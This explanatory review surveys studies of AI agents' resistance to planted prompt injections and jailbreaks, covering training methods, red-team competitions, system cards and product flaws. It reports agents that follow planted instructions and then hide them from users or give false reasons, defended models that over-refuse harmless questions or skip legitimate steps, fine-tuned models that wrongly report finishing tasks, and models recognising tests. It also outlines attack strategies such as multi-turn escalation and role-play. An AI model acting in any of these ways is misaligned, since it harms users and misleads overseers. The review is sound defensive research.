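Training without any attacks lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 37.19% to 28.75%, and training with known attacks lowered it to 26.92% on new ones. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from practice at ordinary tasks, perhaps because an agent that keeps track of its job is harder to distract. Adding attacks contributed less than two points, so little of the fall can be credited to transfer from known attacks to new ones. Even training on the test strategies themselves left the ASR above 25%.

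Attack training made a larger difference on AgentDojo, a standard test in which agents handle simulated email, banking, travel and messaging. The same model's attack success rate was 29.16% before training, 27.08% after clean training and 18.34% after training with attacks. This is better evidence that resistance transfers, since other researchers built AgentDojo's environments.

Clean training can also make a model more likely to follow planted instructions. For the smaller Qwen3 4B, it raised completion of users' tasks on the new benchmark from 38.19% to 68.87%, but also raised the ASR from 25.05% to 32.41%. The original model had probably failed at many planted tasks because it lacked skill, which was also why it failed at users' tasks. Training with attacks brought the ASR down to 22.76% without losing the new skill.

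Mou and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced. GPT-5 followed planted instructions 1.18% of the time under an attack strategy used in earlier benchmarks, but 59.14% of the time under another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates ranged from 3.53% to 63.20%. Both models had learned to refuse harmful requests in chat and could resist a familiar kind of injection. A model that had firmly learned to rank instructions by source should not vary this much with the wording of the attack.

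### Agents that stop too early

An agent's attack success rate can fall simply because the agent does less of its job. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that models trained against planted instructions sometimes skip legitimate steps described in a tool output. In one example, a user authorises a password change and a tool emails a verification code. The original model reads the code and completes the change, but a model with this training asks the user for the code, even though the user had told it to finish without help.

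Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut of reading tool outputs without acting on them, because training repeatedly penalises it for following instructions in those outputs and includes few examples in which following them is right. Over-refusal arises in a similar way when safety data contains too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Dhouib and colleagues show this with 11 tasks on two models, all of which the original models completed. Versions trained by supervised fine-tuning left all 11 unfinished, and versions trained with an existing defence called SecAlign++ left six unfinished. Some of the fine-tuned models wrongly reported that they had finished. The tasks were chosen to illustrate the problem, so these counts don't measure how often it happens.

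Benchmark results give a better idea of the training's downsides. The table shows Gemma 4 12B's results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks can include helpful third-party instructions that the agent needs to follow.

| Defence | AgentDojo tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn tasks completed without attacks | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
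| SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 1.1% | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

SecAlign++ lowered task completion by about 7 points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn. On five other tests of ordinary tool use, the defended model did about as well as the undefended one or better. This fits the proposed shortcut, since the largest loss came on the test where agents most need to act on other people's instructions.

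The RAISED method mostly avoids this drawback. A model invents and solves its own tool-use tasks, including many in which a tool output legitimately names the next step. It then writes planted instructions for some of the tool outputs. A copy of the model is trained to make the same next-word predictions with the planted text present as the original made without it. Irpan and colleagues used the same principle when they trained models to respond to a disguised request as the models had responded to the plain version.

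Both the training method and the choice of training tasks helped Gemma complete more AgentDyn tasks. With the same public training examples, Gemma completed 17.5% of AgentDyn tasks after supervised fine-tuning and 55.5% after training to match the original model's predictions. Using the model's own tasks raised this to 60.0%, or 56.7% without the deliberate emphasis on legitimate guidance.

All of these attacks were static. Dhouib and colleagues tried a tool that adapts attacks to the target, but for most models and defences it never found a successful attack to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness, because a better attacker might still succeed.

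### Single-turn training that carried over to tools

The SecAlign++ result also suggests that single-turn text data can be reused to protect agents against instructions planted in tool outputs. The training examples came from a collection of single-turn instructions and contained no tool calls. Each combined a trusted instruction with a separate piece of untrusted text, in which the developers had planted a second instruction. When Dhouib and colleagues tested the trained model as an agent, they put tool outputs where the untrusted text had been in training. The attack success rate against Gemma on AgentDojo fell from 39.5% to 1.1%.

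Training on single-turn text can therefore produce a defence that works in agents, provided the examples mark which text to trust. Standard refusal datasets don't mark this. The defence also depends on the agent's software correctly labelling every untrusted input before the model sees it.

The strength of the transfer varied. On Nemotron 3 Nano, the same training lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 11.7% to 4.0%. Twice as much training lowered it to 0.7%, but the score on one programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

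### One rule or examples from each channel

A general rule will probably transfer better than examples from one channel. If all the planted text in training looks like a retrieved document, a model can succeed by learning to distrust only that format, and the training won't penalise it for doing so. Varied tasks make such shortcuts less useful. A rule about where text comes from also applies to new kinds of tool output, as long as the model can tell that a tool produced them. SecAlign++ makes this easier by putting all untrusted text in one place, whereas Mishra and colleagues' models had to recognise each channel from its own formatting.

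But a model trained on a hierarchy doesn't necessarily learn it. When a system message conflicts with a user's message, both have some authority, and the model only has to follow the one with more. A web page has no authority of its own, so the model must decide whether the user's task gives it any. Training on the first decision may not prepare a model for the second, which would explain why the two abilities were only loosely connected in the comparison of 37 model variants.

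The existing studies can't settle this question. Guo and colleagues' better results might come from the general rule, but they also started with a more capable model, whose earlier training may well have covered tool outputs. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that larger models need training on fewer channels. The studies also measure different outcomes, from wrong sums to leaked PINs and unauthorised tool calls, and put different amounts of effort into their attacks.

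A fair test would train copies of one capable model on the same number of examples, with equally strong attacks. One copy would train on planted instructions in a single channel, another on planted instructions in several channels, and a third only on conflicts between system and user messages. Researchers would then test all three on adaptive attacks in tool outputs that were not in any copy's training data, and on tasks that require following a tool's legitimate instructions.

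## Human red teams and public competitions

A fixed set of attacks tests a model only against attacks someone has already thought of. Automated attackers can adapt, but only in ways their designers planned for. Human red-teamers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, can adapt more freely. They can work out why a model refused, abandon an approach and try something unrelated. They also use the same interface as the model's users, such as a chat window.

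*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Attack success rates were near zero in most of the original evaluations, but adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. One of the defences was Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model from the same line of work as SecAlign++. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, while an automated search that revised its attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The low rates for SecAlign++ on Gemma also came from fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

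### Thirty minutes with a chat window

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested whether defences that stop automated single-message attacks also stop human attackers in conversation. The four defences all used Llama 3 8B, a small and now long outdated model. RR and Cygnet alter the model's internal activity to keep it from producing harmful content. LAT applies adversarial training to the model's activations, and DeRTa trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

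For each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, a red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the answer covered only part of the request, a second red-teamer started from scratch. A reviewer checked each full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried and another reviewer checked the result. GPT-4o then judged every success the reviewers had approved and rejected between 6% and 12% of them, depending on the defence, so the reported rates are conservative.

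Most of the red-teamers were professionals who had tested at least three leading models before release. The table compares their success rates with those of six automated attacks, each limited to a single message.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
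| Cygnet | 0% (developers' tests) | 0% (developers' tests) | 70.4% |

On the first three defences, people beat the combined automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. The Cygnet comparison is less exact because the automated results came from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. Cygnet looked safer than RR in automated tests, but people broke it more often, so a developer who used those tests to choose between them could have picked the one more vulnerable to people.

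Li, Han and colleagues warn against treating these results as a direct comparison between people and programs. The people could use several turns and three settings for the randomness of replies, but they couldn't see inside the model, as two of the automated attacks could. The people were limited by time and the programs by computation. Human red-teaming also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently.

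The study can't separate the effect of human skill from that of conversation either. Of the successful human attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn, but the red-teamers had no reason to stop at one. Researchers would have to limit the same people to a single message to find out how many of the attacks needed the extra turns. Ha, Kim and colleagues found that many multi-turn jailbreaks still work when condensed into one message, which suggests that some of these attacks didn't need them.

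People can also notice problems that an attack success rate doesn't measure. In a survey afterwards, some red-teamers complained that the defended models refused harmless questions, and one said they wouldn't want to use any of those models.

### People compared with programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people planted instructions in AgentDojo tasks. People and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries each.

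This compares a crowd with a single run of one search program. Only three people attempted all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two. So the program was about as good as a capable individual, and much of the crowd's advantage probably came from many people trying different ideas. Running the program several times might have closed part of the gap.

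Other evidence favours automation. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attempts by 1,674 participants, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If participants chose when to automate, the gap may partly reflect differences in who used automation and which challenges they used it on.

A "human" success rate can include attacks written by a language model, with a person supplying the idea and deciding what to try next. One contestant told Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions, that an AI model had written the text of one of their attacks.

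### Planted instructions under human attack

In 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a month-long competition that covered jailbreaks and planted instructions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and instructions planted in outside data succeeded in 27.1%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for planted instructions.

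The gap appeared in all three categories of harm that included both kinds of attack. The participants and scenarios weren't matched, so differences between them may explain part of the gap. The result is still consistent with the argument that training a model to refuse harmful requests from users gives limited protection against instructions from third parties.

A later competition, whose results were published in 2026, tested only planted instructions. Gray Swan hosted it, and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped with the analysis. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

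An attack counted only if it passed two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, such as making a particular tool call. A language model then checked whether the agent's final turn met the scenario's other criteria. These usually required the agent to hide the attack from the user, and sometimes to give a false reason for its action. Users often read only the final response, so a hidden attack leaves them with no reason to investigate or undo the damage.

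Because of the second test, the headline rates understate how often agents did something harmful. If an agent forwarded an invoice to a stranger and then told the user, the attack failed the test even though the agent had already sent the invoice. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also met the other criteria, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the attempts with a harmful action met the other criteria, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of all attempts, four times its headline rate.

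Other rules made the attackers' job easier. Participants could see the whole conversation, including the user's request, and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters, and turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning by default. They describe the results as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability to a single planted instruction. But the rates aren't a strict limit, because the concealment test lowers them and more skilled attackers could raise them.

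Letting attackers see the agent's responses is more realistic than it may seem. In an earlier Microsoft contest, attackers couldn't read the responses. One winner objected, in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), that a real attacker would test on their own account first. Anyone can do this with a product on general sale, although they still wouldn't know what the victim would ask.

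The 2026 results also varied with the agent's job. Attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time on agents using ordinary tools, 3.13% on agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.51% on coding agents. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suspect these scenarios looked more like the models' safety training data. If they are right, resistance to planted instructions depends on how closely a task resembles the training examples. The coding tasks may also simply have been harder to attack.

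### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which had beaten robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around.

The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models. The 2025 competition found the same pattern.

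Selection could account for much of this. Both crude and good attacks succeed against a weak model, but an attack that beats a strong model has already got past whatever stops the crude ones. The organisers suggest that such attacks exploit weaknesses that many models share in how they follow instructions. Some attacks also needed little change to work in other scenarios and on other models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

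Old attack collections that pool results across models are risky to use as tests, because most of the successful attacks come from models that are easy to break. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from breaking Claude Opus 4.5. A new model could fail against all 44 and still have an attack success rate of 1.6% if it resisted everything else. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for attacks that beat hard-to-break models.

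Such attacks are hard for outsiders to get. The organisers published only 95 successful attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. They shared the full set with the British and American government institutes and gave each developer the data on its own models. This limits misuse, but a developer whose model resists the public attacks learns very little about how the model would do against the best ones. The developer would learn more if the model failed, because even an easy test would have found a weakness.

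The same caution probably applies to MHJ, a collection of 537 conversations that Li, Han and colleagues compiled from their red-teamers' successful attacks. Researchers still replay these conversations against new models, including in the single-turn training experiment on Llama and Qwen. But the red-teamers wrote them to beat defences on a small 2024 model, and like other scripted messages, they don't change in response to a new model's replies. A low success rate on MHJ is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a live attacker.

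There is less evidence about using old attacks as training data, because neither competition trained models on its results. Attacks that beat strong models are scarce, but each should be more useful for training if it exploits a weakness that models share. Nasr and colleagues broke all three defences they tested that were trained on existing attacks. Based on earlier work with image classifiers, they argue that developers need to generate new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training. Guo and colleagues did this in their work on instruction hierarchies.

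### What a low rate means when attempts are cheap

Participants attacked Claude Opus 4.5 about 12,000 times and succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, or roughly 60 times. They succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. A 99.5% failure rate may not deter an attacker who can automate attempts or plant text on a page that thousands of agents read.

The average also includes every failed attempt, but a real attacker can reuse an attack that works. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% therefore reflects how hard it is to find a working attack more than how often that attack succeeds when reused.

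Benchmarks that allow several attempts give a better idea of this risk. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* reported results for one and 15 attempts on an indirect prompt injection benchmark, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes to Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5, but they come from a test with especially strong attacks, so they aren't comparable with the rest. The last column of the table shows what the usual formula for independent attempts predicts.

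| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |

Repeated attempts raised the success rate a lot, but less than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack had a 9.4% chance of success per attempt in half the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average for one attempt would be 4.7%, but even unlimited attempts would succeed in only half the scenarios. A developer therefore can't work out the long-run risk from the one-attempt rate, and needs to test repeated attempts in each scenario.

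Newer models aren't always much harder to attack than their predecessors. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded less than half as often against Claude Opus 5 as against Claude Opus 4.8, but their success rate against GPT 5.6 Sol was almost the same as the 20.8% against GPT 5.5. In the July figures, an attacker with 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 was less likely to succeed than one with a single attempt against GPT 5.6 Sol. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

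### Volunteers and prizes

Competition results depend on who takes part. In the 2026 competition, about 50 people accounted for some 88% of the activity, so the success rates mostly reflect their attempts. They chose to enter and were probably more skilled than most people who might attack a model. However, open contests also attract beginners, and some participants repeatedly submit the same failed attack, which lowers the average success rate.

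Prizes affect what participants try. The 2025 competition offered $171,800, with rewards for the number of successes, for speed, and for being the first to break a model. Rewarding the number of successes encourages people to reuse an attack that works, which raises the success rate. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues gave more points for shorter attacks, so people had a reason to keep shortening an attack that already worked. Each version they cut too far counted as a failed attack and made the model look more robust.

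Participants also learn during a competition. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 28.8% of the time without a defence called Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting may have made the model easier to attack, but learning or a different mix of participants could also explain the difference, because nobody assigned the same people to both versions or made them try equally hard.

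The success rate can vary widely depending on what is counted. In the 2025 competition, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The average success rate per session was 12.7%, and participants eventually elicited every target behaviour from every model.

These problems matter less when comparing models that the same people attacked under the same rules. In the 2026 competition, the models with higher attack success rates didn't have more attackers, so uneven attention probably doesn't explain the ranking. Estimating the danger to a real product is harder. A criminal might spend months on one valuable target, which few volunteers would do for a prize. But the criminal would also have to avoid detection and might not be able to see the victim's conversation.

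## What developers and outside testers report about deployed systems

Most people use a model inside a finished product, such as a chat app or a browser assistant. Developers publish safety results in system cards, which are reports released with new models. Some also give outside testers early access, and security researchers look for flaws in products already on sale. These sources cover newer models than most of the training experiments do, but they reveal much less about the effects of training, because developers rarely describe their safety data in detail and products contain safeguards outside the model.

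### OpenAI's results by surface

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes separate tests on conversations, images and planted instructions. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the filters used in its products, so the results reflect the model's training more closely than the behavior customers see does.

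| Surface | What OpenAI tested | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Attackers that adapt over several turns | Share of cases with no unsafe answer in n attacks | Better than earlier models |
| Image | Forbidden requests that combine text and images | Share of safe responses | Generally better than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Tool output and other outside content | Instructions planted by an automated attacker | Share of queries in which the model resisted | 99.79%, up from 96.23% |
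| Audio | No separate heading | – | – |
| Long context | No separate heading | – | – |

The last two rows refer to the chapters on safety and robustness, where OpenAI has no heading for either surface. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's October card for two related models, also has no heading for either in those chapters. OpenAI may still have used long inputs in tests with other names, such as its agent tests, but neither card has a heading for anything like the many-shot jailbreaking curves that Anil and colleagues measured.

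OpenAI scored the conversation test by attack budget. With a budget of ten, the model passes only if all ten attacks fail. This is stricter than averaging over attempts.

OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained against, so the improvement is good evidence that robustness training can carry over to unfamiliar attackers. It would be evidence of transfer from single messages to conversations only if all the training attacks had been single messages.

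Jailbreaks still sometimes work when a model has no filters. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The image test measures how safely a model responds to text and images together, across several kinds of harm. Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The test doesn't compare these responses with responses to the same requests in text alone, so it can't show how much of a model's safety carried over from text.

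OpenAI also tested agents on harmful requests from users. It graded the agents' actions as well as their final messages, which catches agents that say they refuse but carry out the request anyway, a problem Cartagena and Teixeira found. Astra recognised harmful requests more reliably than its predecessor.

### Low failure rates against a familiar attacker

OpenAI tests its models' resistance to indirect prompt injection and to direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. The table shows how often three of its models failed these tests. The figures for Sol and Luna come from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news article about the October card.

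| Model | Failures, direct attacks | Failures, indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

All three models failed more often against indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and more often against attacks that came through tools and outside content. The direct and indirect tests use different attacks, so part of the gap may come from differences in how hard the attacks are to resist. Mishra and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the planted text the same in every channel, but they used a much smaller model.

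The low rates also depend on the source of the attacks. OpenAI generates them with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to write planted instructions for GPT-5.6's training, and continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. The tests therefore measure resistance to a kind of attacker the models were trained against. People and other programs may find attacks that GPT-Red doesn't.

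OpenAI's results suggest that training on planted instructions works, at least against similar attacks. But OpenAI trained directly against the threat it was testing, so the results aren't evidence that refusal training on single-turn text protects agents.

OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models score near the maximum on them. Scores on the test of direct attacks are now almost as high. Once a model resists 99.99% of the attacks in a test, further improvement will barely change its score, and a new weakness will show up only if the test includes attacks that exploit it.

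Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the November card, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. According to 鲍, OpenAI also found that its models sometimes mistook an obstacle in a test for a prompt injection. A model that makes this mistake may look more cautious than it would be in ordinary work.

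Newer versions can also do worse than older ones. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. A good result for one version therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, even if the same developer releases it only a few months later.

### Anthropic's results for conversations and agents

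Anthropic tests its Claude models on single harmful requests and on multi-turn conversations. Scores on the two kinds of test don't always rise or fall together, as the September results for Claude Mythos 5.1 showed. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled conversations about as safely as Claude Opus 4.8, but its answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted in some discussions of harm reduction (advice meant to make a risky activity less dangerous). On a new multi-turn test about elections, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8.

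Anthropic has tested agents against planted instructions using outside red teams, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays people for attacks that work. The November card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agents, as the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results can't be combined into a ranking because each company writes its own harmful requests, applies its own policies and chooses its own attackers. OpenAI's 0.21%, for example, is an average per query against its own automated attacker, while Gray Swan's benchmark measures success after as many as 15 attempts. Two models could rank differently on these measures.

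### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

Outside testers can apply the same tests to models from several companies. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) did this with 15 closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products, so it may benefit if customers conclude that models need extra protection.

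Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single-message adversarial prompts, and 44 of them (2.19%) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test, each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could reword a request after a refusal, adopt a persona, break a task into parts or escalate gradually. About 52 of these (11.16%) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn attacks |
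|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate is about five times its single-message rate, but the two rates come from different sets of attacks. The multi-turn attacks weren't longer versions of the 2,006 single-message prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that spreading a request over several messages made it five times as likely to succeed.

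Amazon's Nova Micro failed less than half as often in the multi-turn test as in the single-message test. An attacker in a conversation can always begin with a message that works by itself, so conversations shouldn't be much safer if both tests use the same goals and techniques. The lower rate suggests that the tests differed in more than the number of turns.

Extra tries could also account for some of the increase in other models. If an attacker made five independent single-message attempts, each with a 2.19% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time, which is close to Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives 13%, well below its multi-turn rate of 24.68%, so five tries alone wouldn't explain the increase for that model.

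The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per attack or per conversation. Conley and Chang counted about 4.8 attacks per conversation, or roughly 97 conversations per model. The 52 successes against Claude Opus 4.5 could have come from anywhere between about 11 and 52 conversations, so the share of conversations with at least one failure could be anywhere from about a tenth to just over half.

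Cisco chose some of the prompts because they had high success rates, so neither test estimates how often models fail in ordinary use. Conley and Chang also took the verdicts from an existing evaluation process and didn't recheck them. Some successful prompts involved minor harms. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice got through most often in single messages.

The study is more useful for showing that single-message results are a poor guide to results in conversation. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests. Of those eight, five failed more often in conversation and three failed less often. Newer versions weren't always safer. Claude Opus 4.6 failed against 16.20% of multi-turn attacks, somewhat more than Claude Opus 4.5.

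Success also varied with the attacker's strategy, averaging 29.89% across the models for role-play and 20.04% for gradual escalation. The differences between models were much larger. For each of five strategies, the success rate was at least 79 percentage points higher against the most vulnerable model than against the safest. Conley and Chang want companies to publish results for each strategy because a developer who tests only one could miss a weakness to another.

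Grok provides the cleanest comparison because Conley and Chang tested the same model with and without reasoning, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on lowered its multi-turn failure rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. A company that builds a product on Grok chooses this setting, and its customers may never know which one they are using.

### Safeguards around the model

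The tests by Cisco and many of those by OpenAI deliberately leave out the rest of the product. A finished product usually has several layers of protection besides the model's own refusals:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model extra safety instructions |
| Input filter | Checks a request before the model answers it |
| Output filter | Checks an answer before the user sees it |
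| Account checks | Apply stricter rules to users who seem likely to cause harm |
| Permissions | Limit which files, accounts and tools an agent can use |
| Confirmation steps | Make an agent ask the user before it takes certain actions |
| Monitoring | Looks for harmful behaviour during or after use |

An agent might read a stranger's email and try to follow an instruction planted in it to forward an invoice. The attack fails if the agent has no permission to send email, or if it has to ask first and the user says no. Someone who saw only that the user was unharmed might wrongly credit the model's training.

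OpenAI uses trained refusals together with filters and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for cyberattacks. For GPT-6 Astra, it also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers potentially high risk, so the same request can get different answers for different users. Another safeguard combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. This can reveal a danger that no single conversation shows, and helps against attackers who start a new conversation after every refusal.

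These layers can completely hide a weakness in the model. In October 2026, SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version, tested with OpenAI's biology filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. The versions with all the finished product's safeguards refused every time.

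A tester with access only to the product would have found no problem. SecureBio could see the weakness because OpenAI had provided a version without the filters. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even with the filters off. This change to the model did not alter the product's behaviour on the test.

This case also shows that a new model may not keep its predecessor's refusals. SecureBio had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with the filters off, and it refused such requests. The test can't identify why the refusals were lost. OpenAI may have changed the training data, the training method or something else.

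Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos. If Fable blocks a request that Mythos answers, the difference comes from the safeguards.

A few paragraphs of instructions can change how safely a model behaves. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 through its API, which lets programmers use the model without a system prompt, and through the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. The model handled harmful requests better on the website, in both single messages and conversations. Anthropic also saw an improvement from the website's instructions with Claude Mythos 5.1. A company that uses the same model through the API may therefore get less safe behaviour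 unless it adds similar instructions.

Safeguards outside the model are valuable to users, even when individual layers are imperfect. But they make it hard to judge the effect of safety training by testing the finished product, because a refusal may come from the model, a filter or the system prompt. To measure the model's contribution, testers need to turn off the other layers, as SecureBio did.

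### Flaws found in real products

Failures in products are also hard to trace to training. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), written for the technology news site The Next Web, describes four cases in which security researchers broke AI agents during about ten days in July 2026. Because these were research findings, they show what attackers could do to real products but not how often anyone had done it.

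Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude work with web pages and online accounts. The security company Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could trigger some of Claude's built-in tasks by faking a click from the user. Claude would then read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, because Claude then read the data silently.

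The fault was in software that accepted a fake click as the user's. This wasn't an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker didn't plant an instruction in a page or an email, and the requested task was one that Claude was supposed to perform. Safety training on text would not have fixed that software, which needs to verify that a click is real before it starts a task. The confirmation setting affected how serious the flaw was, though it had nothing to do with Claude's refusals.

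Another of the July cases involved poisoned memory, which is closer to prompt injection because the attacker's content reaches the agent through information it has stored. A stored instruction can also affect later tasks, after the user has closed the page or message it came from. A test that starts every task with an empty memory would miss this kind of attack.

A single working demonstration proves that a product has a weakness, but a collection of them can't show how common failures are, because researchers publish the attacks that work and seldom count the ones that don't. Real victims may not notice an attack, particularly if the agent hides what it did, as most scenarios in the 2026 injection competition required. Companies may also fix flaws without announcing them. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how often agents encountered planted instructions and how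 often they followed them.

Developers can also test models on records of real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. In the simulations, monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a list of incidents, this test has a known number of tasks. But it covers only one company's coding work and wasn't designed to measure how often agents follow a stranger's instructions.

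System cards don't usually report how often models fail in everyday use. OpenAI builds its main tests of harmful requests from difficult conversations, including ones that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A model that fails 5% of such a test might fail far less often with typical users, or more often against a determined attacker.

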